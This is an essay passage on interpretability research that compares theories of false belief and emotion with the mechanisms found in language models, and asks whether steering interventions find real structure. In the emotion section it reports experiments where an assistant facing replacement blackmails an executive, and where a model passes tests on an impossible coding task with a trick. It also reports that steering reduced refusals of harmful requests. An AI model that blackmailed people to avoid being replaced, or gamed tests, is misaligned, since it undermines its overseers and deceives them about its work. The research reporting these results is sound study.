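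## False beliefs: a special mechanism or a general one

To say what Ann loves, a model has to record what goes with Ann. It may also have to record what she believes, which can differ from what is true. Psychologists study this ability in people with the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, another character moves it to a box. The child being tested then says where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the marble has moved. Four-year-olds usually get this right, while three-year-olds often choose the box.

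Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's thoughts theory of mind. Some think it depends on a possibly innate mechanism dedicated to reasoning about minds. Others think children pass the task once they have the general abilities it requires, such as understanding that a representation can differ from reality and setting aside their own knowledge about the marble.

### Photographs and signposts

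In 1990, Deborah Zaitchik designed a similar task without a false belief. Someone photographs the marble in the basket, and Anne moves it to the box while the photograph is developing. The child has to say where the marble is in the photograph. If theory of mind has its own mechanism, some people might have trouble with beliefs but not with photographs.

Many autistic children fit this description. *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients* (Apperly, Samson and colleagues, 2007) cites three studies in which these children did significantly better with photographs or drawings than with beliefs. Typically developing children, by contrast, found Zaitchik's photographs at least as hard as beliefs. Brain imaging also seems to support a dedicated mechanism. The right temporo-parietal junction, a region near the right ear, responds more to stories about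 false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs.

Adults, too, are slightly faster at answering questions about false beliefs than about outdated photographs. In *Evidence for a Weak but Reliable Processing Advantage for False Beliefs*, Samuel, Cole and colleagues (2023) showed 136 people videos of a woman who put a gift in a drawer, photographed it and left. In some videos, a man then moved the gift. When he had moved it, participants took an average of 1,035 milliseconds to say where the woman thought the gift was and 1,098 to say where the photograph would show it. Samuel and colleagues could not rule out that this difference arose because people have more practice thinking about beliefs than about photographs.

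The main objection to the photograph task is that the photograph isn't false. It correctly shows where the marble was, whereas Sally's belief is wrong about where the marble is now. In *Social cognitive impairment and autism*, Leekam (2016) defends the general account and prefers a task with a signpost. The sign points to an ice-cream van at the playground, but the van moves to the church, so the sign is wrong about where the van is now. Children who do well with false signs also tend to do well with false beliefs, and training on one can improve performance on the other. Neither is true of photographs and beliefs. Autistic children did as badly with false signs and signals as with false beliefs, so their difficulty may be with misrepresentation in general.

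Language may matter as well. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (2017) notes that deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign also pass photograph tasks but struggle with false-belief tasks. These children had less access to language early in life, which is a more likely cause of this difficulty than a damaged mechanism for reasoning about minds.

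The evidence from the brain is also open to dispute. Apperly and colleagues gave 11 patients with brain damage wordless versions of both tasks, in which the patients did not know where the object really was. Each patient either passed both tasks or failed both. Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta (2011), in *False belief vs. false photographs*, found that photograph stories put a heavy load on working memory, which reduces activity in the right temporo-parietal junction. The region may therefore respond less to photograph stories because they are harder to keep in mind, rather than because it specialises in beliefs.

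### Looking back for a belief

Language models can solve false-belief tasks, but stories like those in the tasks are common in their training text, so the models may have memorised the pattern. They have also failed on unfamiliar versions of the tasks. On stories chosen to be difficult, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024, scored 9% and 0%.

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses simpler stories that can be changed one piece at a time. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and the prompt tells the model to answer "unknown" if the character in the question has no belief about the contents. Some versions add sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95% of the questions correctly without these sentences and 92% with them. No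 character comes to hold a false belief, so the stories test whether a model can track who knows what.

Prakash and colleagues proposed a causal model in which the network labels everything by its order. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first container and beer is the first drink. For the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", the causal model works like this:

1. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels "second character" and "second container" together with "second drink".
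2. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their labels to the last token. Attention matches them with the labels at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink".
3. Attention then matches "second drink" with the same label at "coffee" and retrieves the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call steps 2 and 3 lookbacks. In each, the model puts one copy of a label next to information it may need later, and another copy, the pointer, where it needs that information. This suits a network that reads from left to right, because the question isn't available while the network processes the story.

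To test step 3, they used a second story in which Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea", the first drink. They copied the activation at the last token from this story into the original one. The model should output "tea" if the activation contained the word, and "beer" if it contained the pointer "first drink". "Beer" is not the right answer in either story. The model consistently output "beer" when they patched any layer from 34 to 52. When they patched layers after 56, it output "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories.

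They tested the earlier steps with 80 pairs each. In one test they swapped the two sentences of the story, so that beer came second, and copied the activations at "beer" and "coffee" into the original. The words were the same and only their order differed, yet the model now gave the other drink. These are the layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct in which the predicted changes occurred:

| Information | Place | Layers |
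|---|---|---|
| Labels of characters and containers | their own words | 20–34 |
| Labels stored with the drink | the word for the drink | 33–38 |
| Pointer to the drink | last token | 34–52 |
| The drink itself | last token | after 56 |

These steps are a form of variable binding and are not specific to minds, since a model could use them to answer questions about what Carla poured as well as what she believes. The sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions" is different, because the model has to use it to infer what Bob knows. Prakash and colleagues changed activations so that the model would treat Bob as having seen Carla, and checked whether its answer changed from "unknown" to "coffee". Changing activations at the observation sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and changing them at the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. In between, neither change worked alone, but both together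 did. This pattern is expected of another lookback, because changing only the pointer or only the stored label would break the match between them. Prakash and colleagues suspect that this lookback retrieves Carla's label, but this is less certain.

The other two models, the larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and the smaller Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, gave similar results. Stories from another dataset, BigToM, which include actual false beliefs, did too, although Llama stored the information in different subspaces for them. With three characters, none of the models could reliably use the sentences about observation. The experiments also had no control like the photograph, so they cannot show whether the third lookback is specific to minds.

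### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, added such a control, along with one in computer code. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and used three matched tasks:

| Task | Outdated version | Up-to-date version |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away before Bob moves it to Juniper Lane | Alice sees Bob move the truck |
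| Photograph | The photographer takes a picture before Bob moves the truck | The photographer takes it afterwards |
| Code | `b = a.copy()`, then an item in `a` changes | `b = a`, then an item in `a` changes |

In Python, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list, so `b` keeps the old item when `a` changes. With `b = a`, both names refer to one list, so `b` changes too. The model has to identify where Alice would look for the truck, where the photograph shows it, or what `b` contains.

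Sahin and colleagues wanted to separate divergence (whether the belief, photograph or list has kept its old content after a change) from the answer itself, so they paired stories that differ in divergence but have the same answer. In one, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane and Alice doesn't see it move. In the other, it moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue and she sees it move. Alice would go to Elm Avenue in both stories. If an attention head carries divergence, patching its output from the first story into the second should change the answer to Juniper Lane. To find heads that carry the answer, they kept divergence the same and changed the location.

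They patched each of Qwen's 1,920 heads at the last token. The heads that mattered most for divergence were in layers 29 to 35, and those that mattered most for the answer were in layers 36 to 46. The two patterns of effects across all heads correlated at only 0.21. When both divergence and the answer changed, the effects correlated at 0.98 with the sum of the two patterns, and at 0.99 in Gemma-2-27B-it, the other model they checked.

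Much the same heads tracked divergence in all three tasks. The pattern for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the one for photographs and at 0.87 with the one for code. To find out whether the heads also carried the same signal, Sahin and colleagues took 22 divergence heads from the belief task and calculated how their average output differed between outdated and up-to-date prompts. They did this separately for each task, then added the resulting directions to the heads' outputs. The table shows the shift towards the wrong answer, as a percentage of the shift produced by the task's own direction:

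| Tested on | Belief direction | Photograph direction | Code direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

On the belief task, the model's belief direction shifted the log-odds by 20.9 more than a random direction of the same size, while the photograph direction shifted them by 23.2. A direction learned from lists of letters and digits therefore affects what the model says about Alice, though the weaker transfer in the other rows suggests that each task also involves something specific to it.

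To test how divergence affects the answer, Sahin and colleagues subtracted four times the average difference in activations between false-belief and true-belief stories, just before layer 42. In false-belief stories, the answer heads had attended mostly to the truck's old location, and now attended more to the current one. But the model's answer switched to the current location in only 5.3% of these stories, presumably because the model had given the old one a much higher probability. The opposite change in true-belief stories switched 31.1% of answers. Restoring the answer heads' original queries undid 21% of the shift in log-odds in false-belief stories and 58% in true-belief stories, so divergence must also affect the answer by other routes.

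### What could still be specific to beliefs

In the belief and photograph stories, the outdated location always comes first, so a head that seems to track divergence might just make the model choose the first place mentioned. Sahin and colleagues could separate divergence from position in code, where the similarities between the divergence heads' outputs followed the difference between `b = a.copy()` and `b = a` (0.85) much more closely than any measure of position (0.21 at most). But in a more varied set of programs, position fitted better (0.41 against 0.29). The best evidence against the position explanation is that patching the heads still shifted the answer when the right answer was at the same position in both programs.

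The heads may also carry a simpler signal than a comparison with reality. They responded to whether the program queried a copied list, even when the item in question had never changed. This looks more like a signal to use the old version than a signal that the old version is wrong. If so, the objection to the photograph task also applies here, because all three tasks are about something outdated. A better test would use a belief that was never true. For example, Anne could tell Sally that the marble is in a drawer where it has never been. If the same heads matter when the model answers "the drawer", they track more than the difference between old and new.

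Sahin and colleagues say that their results do not rule out computations specific to beliefs. These would most likely occur before the last token, where they did no patching. By the last token, the model has already computed whether the belief, photograph or list is up to date, and the relevant clues differ between tasks. For Alice's belief, the model has to use what she saw. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, show that inferring a belief from what a character saw is a separate step. When a model had to infer a belief from which of two painters a character had seen, swapping the painters changed the answer in about 99% of cases. When the story stated the belief, information about what the character saw hardly affected the answer.

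Steele and colleagues also found a mechanism that is specific to belief, but in a weaker sense. They used DAS on stories such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." One subspace held the colour whether the question was about Anna or about reality. Two other subspaces, at the end of the question, selected which colour the model would report, and the one for belief had little effect on questions about reality. But this experiment compared belief only with reality. In a companion paper, they report that models use a shared selector for counterfactuals, pictures and other times, so the selector does not seem to be specific to reasoning about minds.

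The lookback that Prakash and colleagues found for observation is a better candidate for a special mechanism, and a small change to their stories would test it. Researchers could replace Bob with a security camera that can or cannot record Carla, and ask the model what the recording shows. If patching between the Bob stories and the camera stories works, the model uses a general mechanism even to decide what Bob knows.

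### What the model's solution means for people

One argument for a dedicated mechanism is that nobody could pass the false-belief task without one. The results for Qwen weaken this argument, because a system trained on text can pass a simple version largely with parts that it also uses for photographs and Python lists. The results would still weaken it, though less, if Qwen also had a mechanism for beliefs that nobody has found.

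But even if a general mechanism is enough for a model, people may use a different one. They might have a dedicated mechanism because it is faster, or because they developed it through years of practice with other people. The evidence that they do have one comes from brain scans, response times and studies of autistic children, and what we find inside Qwen doesn't change how we should interpret that evidence.

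It is also unclear how much of people's ability text can explain. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 models with 613 people on stories like Sally's. Only 14 models were reliably sensitive to whether the character knew that the object had moved. The best model scored 74.5%, against 82.7% for people, and no model's probabilities fully accounted for people's answers. The largest models had about 32 billion parameters, and accuracy rose by about 8 points with each tenfold increase in size, so larger models may close the gap in accuracy. There was also a smaller effect of wording. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the last sentence said what the character "thinks" than when it said where the character looks. The effect in people was within the range found in models, so text does seem able to explain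 it.

The results for Qwen do not directly support the general account of people either. Qwen uses much of the same mechanism for beliefs and photographs, but typically developing children's skill with one does not predict their skill with the other. The general ability that Leekam defends links beliefs with false signs, not photographs. Qwen may therefore have a general solution that differs from the one children learn, if they learn one at all.

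## Emotion: categories, dimensions and the statistics of text

Psychologists disagree about how to classify emotions. Paul Ekman held that people have a small number of distinct basic emotions. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) lists his six as anger, fear, disgust, sadness, enjoyment and surprise. In 1980, James Russell instead arranged emotions in a circle with two dimensions, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how activated or calm the person is). Excitement is pleasant and high in arousal, contentment is pleasant and low in arousal, and depression is unpleasant and low in arousal.

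Ekman treats fear and anger as two separate emotions, whereas Russell places them near each other on his circle because both are unpleasant and involve high arousal.

Russell later included categories in his theory. According to *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), he came to treat valence and arousal as describing "core affect", a continuous state that underlies emotions. In this account, an emotion arises when people attribute this state to a cause and label it with a category from their culture. For example, someone who feels pleasantly agitated after an unexpected gift might call the feeling surprise or excitement.

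Russell's original evidence came mostly from words. Three of the four analyses used the way participants sorted, compared or placed 28 English adjectives such as "delighted", "tense" and "tired". The fourth used 343 people's reports of how they felt at the time, which they also gave by responding to adjectives. Ekman relied more on faces, and asked people in different cultures to match photographs of expressions to emotions.

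Language models learn from words too. If a model's representations of emotions form a circle, the circle might reflect feelings themselves or only how people write about them.

### Vectors for 171 emotions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, where they work. They started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, the model wrote stories about a character with that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The instructions banned the word and its direct synonyms, so a story about a nervous character might mention sweaty palms instead.

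The researchers ran the stories through the model and recorded the residual stream about two thirds of the way through the layers. They averaged these activations within each story, starting from the 50th token, and then across all the stories for each emotion. To get each emotion's vector, they subtracted the average for all emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral dialogues.

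The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asked for more. Changing one digit in the prompt, which raised the dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, made the "terrified" vector more active in the later layers.

The 171 vectors vary most along a direction that runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, which accounts for 26% of their variation. The second direction accounts for 15% and separates calm states from agitated ones. For the 45 words that had human ratings, the first direction correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66.

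This is roughly Russell's circle, but it leaves 59% of the variation unexplained. When the researchers sorted the vectors into ten clusters, anger and fear ended up in different ones, which we would not expect from valence and arousal alone. The clusters don't match Ekman's list either, since "afraid", "disgusted" and "surprised" share a cluster with 38 other words. Neither the circle nor the clusters are strong evidence for a theory, because the analysis that produced the circle always gives a first and a second direction, and the researchers chose the number of clusters.

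Some of the opposition between emotions also comes from the method. Subtracting the overall average makes the 171 vectors add up to zero, so some pairs had to point away from each other. It is still informative that particular emotions, such as joy and sadness, are opposed.

### What the vectors do

Sofroniew and colleagues then used the vectors to steer the model, adding them to its activations to change its behaviour. In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

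Two other experiments tested misbehaviour. In the first, an earlier version of the model played an assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In the second, the model had to write a function that sums a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible, and it could pass the tests only with a trick that fails on other lists. The table shows how often the model used blackmail or the trick. The added or subtracted vector was 5% of the typical size of the activations.

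| Steering | Blackmail | Trick |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Valence seems to explain the preferences fairly well. The more pleasant an emotion, the more its vector tended to be active for activities the model preferred (a correlation of 0.76). But valence does not explain the blackmail, because adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made it less common. Arousal doesn't seem to explain it either. Desperation and nervousness are both unpleasant and tense, yet subtracting "desperate" reduced blackmail while subtracting "nervous" increased it, apparently because the model then had fewer moral reservations. Adding a small amount of anger increased blackmail, but adding more did not, because the model revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its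 leverage.

### A circle in one study and a V in another

Two other studies in 2026 looked for valence and arousal in open-weight models. Both used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral, but they found different shapes.

Sun and colleagues computed a vector for each emotion by averaging the activations for its comments and subtracting the average for neutral ones. They asked the model to rate the valence and arousal of each label, and fitted two axes to these ratings. In Llama 3.1 8B, the emotions' positions on the axes correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. Sun and colleagues describe the layout as a circle, and found similar layouts in two Qwen3 models.

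The high correlations are partly due to the fitting, since a flexible method can match 27 ratings fairly well even if they are arbitrary. The next section discusses controls for this problem. In a better test, on 44,728 English words that people had rated, the correlation was still 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends more on the situation, which a single word does not supply.

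The evidence for a circle is also weaker than it looks. The measure of circularity divides the emotions' average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of those distances, so a perfect ring would have an infinite score. Llama scored 4.1, and the Qwen models scored 3.1 and 2.8. Points scattered evenly over a whole disc would score about 2.8, so only Llama's layout looks much like a ring.

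Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, instead asked models to name the emotion in each comment and kept the activations for correct answers. They trained a classifier to tell each pair of emotions apart and used its accuracy as the distance between the two. A map drawn from these distances was V-shaped, with neutral at the point and the pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. Some psychologists now prefer this shape to a circle, because strong feelings of either kind tend to be more arousing than weak ones. The maps matched human ratings significantly better than chance in 36 of 42 layers in Gemma 2 9B, 17 of 32 in Mistral 7B, and 34 of 80 in Llama 3 70B.

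One reason for the difference is that Sun and colleagues subtracted the neutral comments, so their map has no neutral point where the arms of a V could meet. They also fitted their axes to ratings, while Choi and Weber drew their map before comparing it with ratings.

Choi and Weber also report that the variation in Gemma is spread over about 17 dimensions, which would mean that valence and arousal explain little of it. But the classifiers for Gemma were right more than 90% of the time on average, so nearly all the distances were close to their maximum. Twenty points all equally far apart need 19 dimensions, whatever the points represent. The 17 dimensions may therefore reflect how Choi and Weber measured distance more than the structure of emotions in Gemma.

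### What counting words can produce

A sceptic can explain all these shapes without mentioning feelings. A model that learns to predict text must learn which contexts each emotion word appears in. Words for pleasant feelings appear in similar contexts, and so do words for agitated ones. Any method that turns contexts into vectors will therefore place the words in each group close together.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose we count how often four emotion words appear near four other words:

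| | "wonderful" | "awful" | "shouted" | "sighed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "thrilled" | 9 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| "serene" | 9 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| "furious" | 1 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| "gloomy" | 1 | 9 | 3 | 7 |

Every column has an average of 5. Subtracting it turns "thrilled" into (4, −4, 2, −2) and "gloomy" into (−4, 4, −2, 2). The first axis, valence, is the contrast between "wonderful" and "awful". It accounts for 80% of the remaining variation and separates "thrilled" and "serene" from "furious" and "gloomy". The second axis, arousal, is the contrast between "shouted" and "sighed". It accounts for the other 20% and separates "thrilled" and "furious" from "serene" and "gloomy", so each quadrant contains one word.

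Sofroniew and colleagues largely accept this point. They expect that a simple embedding model, which turns text into vectors, might find a similar structure in their stories or even in the emotion words alone, and they treat the geometry only as a check that their vectors make sense. They didn't run that comparison. *Data-Driven Decoding of Russell's Circumplex Model of Affect* (2026) comes closer to it, and reports that an embedding space reproduces most of Russell's circle. But "tense" was slightly pleasant in this space, and "sad" was less unpleasant and more aroused than on Russell's circle. The study attributes the result for "sad" to the embeddings capturing the word in more expressive contexts. We would expect such deviations if the geometry follows how people use the words.

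The ban on emotion words in Claude's stories only partly answers the objection. The stories written for "serene" never contain the word, so the vectors can't come from counting it. But the model wrote those stories in response to that word, so they reflect what it had learned about how people use it. The Tylenol example shows that the model also connects emotions with situations in a sophisticated way. It doesn't show that the model's emotion vectors would form a circle for any reason other than the patterns in its training text.

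Training text also contains the theories. Textbooks describe Ekman's list and Russell's circle, and psychologists have published valence and arousal ratings for thousands of words. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to rate emotion words, its ratings correlated with published human ones at 0.92 for valence and 0.90 for arousal. A model might match human ratings because it has learned how people use the words, or because the published ratings were in its training text.

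### How the choice of emotions shapes the answer

In the example above, we would have found only the valence axis if we had chosen only "thrilled" and "furious". The second axis appears because the four words cover all four quadrants.

Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, deliberately chose 20 of the 171 emotions to cover every quadrant of Russell's circle. Jeong says this was only a practical way to get a balanced set and notes that supporters of basic emotions reject the circle. The choice is sensible for testing whether steering works, but would be poor for testing Russell's theory, because the selection already contains variation in both valence and arousal.

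The choice of emotions can also remove part of the circle. GoEmotions has no labels for calm, sleepy or bored, and its clearest example of a calm, pleasant feeling is relief. Choi and Weber used only emotions that a model had identified correctly at least 100 times, which excluded relief (55 times in Gemma and 40 in Mistral). They may have found a V partly because they lacked calm, pleasant emotions that could have filled the gap. Sofroniew and colleagues' list, by contrast, includes "serene", "relaxed" and "sleepy".

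*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) tested one effect of the word list by applying the same 171 words to a Gemma model without assistant training. Of these, 93 fell on the unpleasant side. This tilt comes from the list rather than from the model, because human ratings of the words predicted an even stronger tilt. Of the 161 words compared, the ratings put 101 on the unpleasant side, while Gemma put 88 there.

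A more basic limitation is that the studies of Claude, GoEmotions and Gemma all compute one vector for each English label. This method cannot reveal an emotion that English has no word for, and it assumes that each label stands for something separate.

### Why steering does not decide between the theories

Steering answers one version of the objection, that the emotion vectors are only a by-product of learning to predict text. If that were true, changing the vectors should not have systematically affected the model's behavior. It did, so the model uses at least some of the information in them.

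Another defense of the comparison with people is that human taxonomies may come partly from language. Russell's participants had spent their lives reading and hearing emotion words, and in Russell's later theory, culture supplies the labels. If so, people and models agree partly because they learned from the same language. But if a model can learn the circle from text, people's judgments about words are not strong evidence that feelings themselves have this structure.

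Evidence that does not depend on words would help. Choi and Weber analysed brain recordings from 123 people who watched 28 emotional video clips, and again found a V. They warn that the result comes from a single dataset and does not show that brains and models encode emotion in the same way. The choice of stimuli could matter here too, because the dataset's creators picked clips to represent nine categories, one of them neutral.

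We cannot use steering to decide between categories and dimensions, because it works with both. Sofroniew and colleagues steered with vectors for single emotions. Sun and colleagues steered along axes for valence and arousal, and valence steering shifted the valence of the model's text by about 0.75 points in either direction on a five-point scale. Any emotion vector can be described as an amount of valence, an amount of arousal and a remainder, so success with one kind of steering isn't evidence against the other account.

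The effects may also have more to do with vocabulary than with emotion. When Sun and colleagues increased arousal, Llama's refusals of harmful requests fell from 86.5% to 59.5%. They argue that refusals depend on tokens such as "can't", which lie towards the calm and unpleasant side of the map, so adding arousal makes these tokens less likely. In support of this, refusals fell to 26% without any steering when they stopped the model from updating its scores for 21 tokens typical of refusing or complying. Doing the same to 21 random tokens had no effect.

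Choi and Weber's steering experiment raises the same suspicion. Three people rated sentences that Llama 3 70B wrote while the researchers steered it towards joy or anger. The joyful sentences scored 7.3 out of 10 for valence and the angry ones 1.1, so the steering clearly worked. But the angry sentences were barely coherent, and about 40% of their recognisable words were swear words. The steering direction for anger might represent the emotion or mostly make swearing more likely.

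Finally, experiments on a language model cannot test claims in theories of human emotion about people's bodies and brains, such as Ekman's claims about facial expressions. Sofroniew and colleagues also point out that human emotions usually last, whereas Claude's emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The same vectors represent emotions in the user, the assistant and fictional characters.

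Reichman and colleagues relate their findings to a debate in neuroscience about whether each emotion has its own brain region or whether emotions arise from general-purpose systems. They found that information about emotions is spread across many neurons and layers in language models, which they see as supporting a version of the second view for models. But neural networks spread most kinds of information this way, so we would probably see the same result whichever view is right about people.

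### Tests that could separate the explanations

The easiest test is a comparison with static word vectors, which are built from counts like those in the table and represent a word the same way in every context. Researchers could compute them for the 171 words and check how well they match the human ratings. If they reach about 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal, we learn nothing from Claude's geometry that we could not learn from word counts. If they match only for valence, the model's representation of situations probably contributes to its match for arousal.

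For a second test, researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text without passages that describe theories of emotion or list ratings. If emotions form a circle in both models, the second model did not copy it from psychologists. To test the influence of emotion words, researchers could also remove those, as Jumelet and colleagues did with "any" and "ever", and check whether situations such as winning a prize or losing a job still line up by valence and arousal.

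Other languages offer a third test. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) found that valence and arousal organise both English and Chinese emotion words in a language model. Reichman and colleagues found similar emotion geometry in texts in several languages, including German and Hindi. But models trained on many languages share some representations between them, so the structure for Hindi may partly come from English. Training a separate model on each language would be a better test, especially for languages that divide emotions differently. On the Pacific atoll of Ifaluk, for example, the anthropologist Catherine Lutz described the word "fago", which covers compassion, love and sadness. There is too little text in that language to train a model, so researchers would need to find similar differences between languages with more text.

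The most direct test would use fear and anger, on which the theories disagree. Researchers could split each emotion's vector into a part explained by valence and arousal and a remainder, then steer a model with each part as it continues a story about someone facing a threat. If the two dimensions are enough, the first part should produce the full effect, and fear and anger should lead to similar stories. If the categories matter, the remainder of the fear vector should make the character run, and that of the anger vector should make the character fight. The "desperate" and "nervous" vectors have opposite effects on blackmail, which suggests that the remainder matters in Claude. Splitting those two vectors in the same way would show whether it does.

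## Whether interventions find structure or create it

In the cases so far, researchers changed a direction in a model, saw the model behave as a theory predicts, and inferred that it was probably already using something like the theory's variable. But they usually had to search for that direction, and a search with enough freedom can succeed even in a model that has no such variable. Researchers first met this problem with probes.

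### What a probe can learn by itself

Suppose we train a probe to tell nouns from verbs. The activations at "dog" differ from those at "run" simply because the words are different. A powerful probe can therefore memorize the activation pattern for each word, along with whether that word is a noun or a verb. Its accuracy would then show that the model distinguishes between words, but not that it groups them into nouns and verbs.

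Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to measure how well a probe can score by memorising words. They gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be a 3 and "run" always a 1. Nothing in the model corresponds to these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising words. If one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels, and another scores 96% and 60%, the second is better evidence about the model, although it is slightly less accurate on parts of speech.

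DAS also learns from labels, the words it should make more likely, so the CausalGym benchmark also tested it with the arbitrary answers "dog" and "give". Its score on these words, calculated by subtracting its selectivity from its odds score, is 7.4. With natural logarithms, that means the odds changed by a factor of about 1,600. DAS could thus connect the grammar of a sentence to unrelated words.

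In the fifteen-language study, Boguraev and colleagues used unrelated words only to test directions they had already learned. Their control shows that a direction is specific, but not that the search would have failed if they had run it on unrelated words.

### A pathway the model does not use

An intervention can also produce the right answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and the output is their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit carries the number to the output. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

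If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit changes the output to 5, as it should. We can also patch along the direction that combines the first two units equally, (0.71, 0.71, 0). The source is further along this direction because its first unit is larger. Patching spreads that difference equally over the first two units, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, even though the third unit is still 1.

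The misleading direction works for every pair of inputs, so testing it on new numbers would not expose it.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2. The model read sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off after words like "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The researchers used DAS to look for a direction that encodes the order of the names. They searched one MLP block, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% means the model has no preference on average.

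| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All activations inside the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction inside the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing everything in the MLP block slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, while replacing a single direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. We would expect this if the intervention had activated a pathway that is normally idle. MLP blocks are especially prone to this problem because they have many directions that do nothing. The block in GPT-2 has 3,072 internal activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions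 cannot affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to this illusion, and further experiments supported the direction they found there. This is reassuring for most of the work on syntax, which also intervened there. The study of islands also searched inside MLP blocks, so the comparison in the table would be useful for those results.

### Is it an illusion?

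In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations normally vary in ways that later parts of the network ignore, so even a good direction will usually include some of this variation. They also count changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had preferred the other measure because several components often contribute to one answer, and three with effects of the size they had measured could together reverse it.

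Wu and colleagues also applied the test from the table's third row to the copying network. They removed the part of the third unit's direction that cannot affect the output, which left (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seemed to reject the one unit that carries the number.

This result depends on the vector's length. The patching formula requires a direction of length one, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. If we rescale it to length one, the output is exactly 5 and the third unit passes. Rescaling removes the problem, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that it would make the problem worse. However, the misleading direction then passes too, because the output of such a small network depends on only one direction. The example therefore can't show whether the test works in GPT-2.

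A better reason to doubt the distinction in the copying network is that the misleading direction and the third unit exchange roles if we rotate the coordinates of the hidden layer, so neither is more real than the other. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this exchange, but argue that the same reasoning doesn't apply to the direction in GPT-2, because the rotation would have to mix the MLP block with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. The objection to the word "illusion" is therefore stronger for the copying network than for GPT-2.

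### Matching any algorithm to any network

DAS rotates the activations before swapping part of them. A more flexible method could recode them with any reversible function, which researchers call an alignment map, but the results become almost meaningless if there is no limit on the map.

A small example, based on one in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* by Geiger and colleagues, shows why. The task, as in the first section, is to judge whether two pairs of items match. The obvious algorithm works out P, whether the items in the first pair are equal, and Q, whether the items in the second pair are equal, then answers "yes" if P and Q are both true or both false.

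A different circuit stores P in its first slot, but nothing reads that slot. Its second slot computes the answer from all four items in one step, and the output copies that answer. No slot stores Q, but we can still "find" Q by defining it as 1 when the two slots hold the same value and 0 otherwise.

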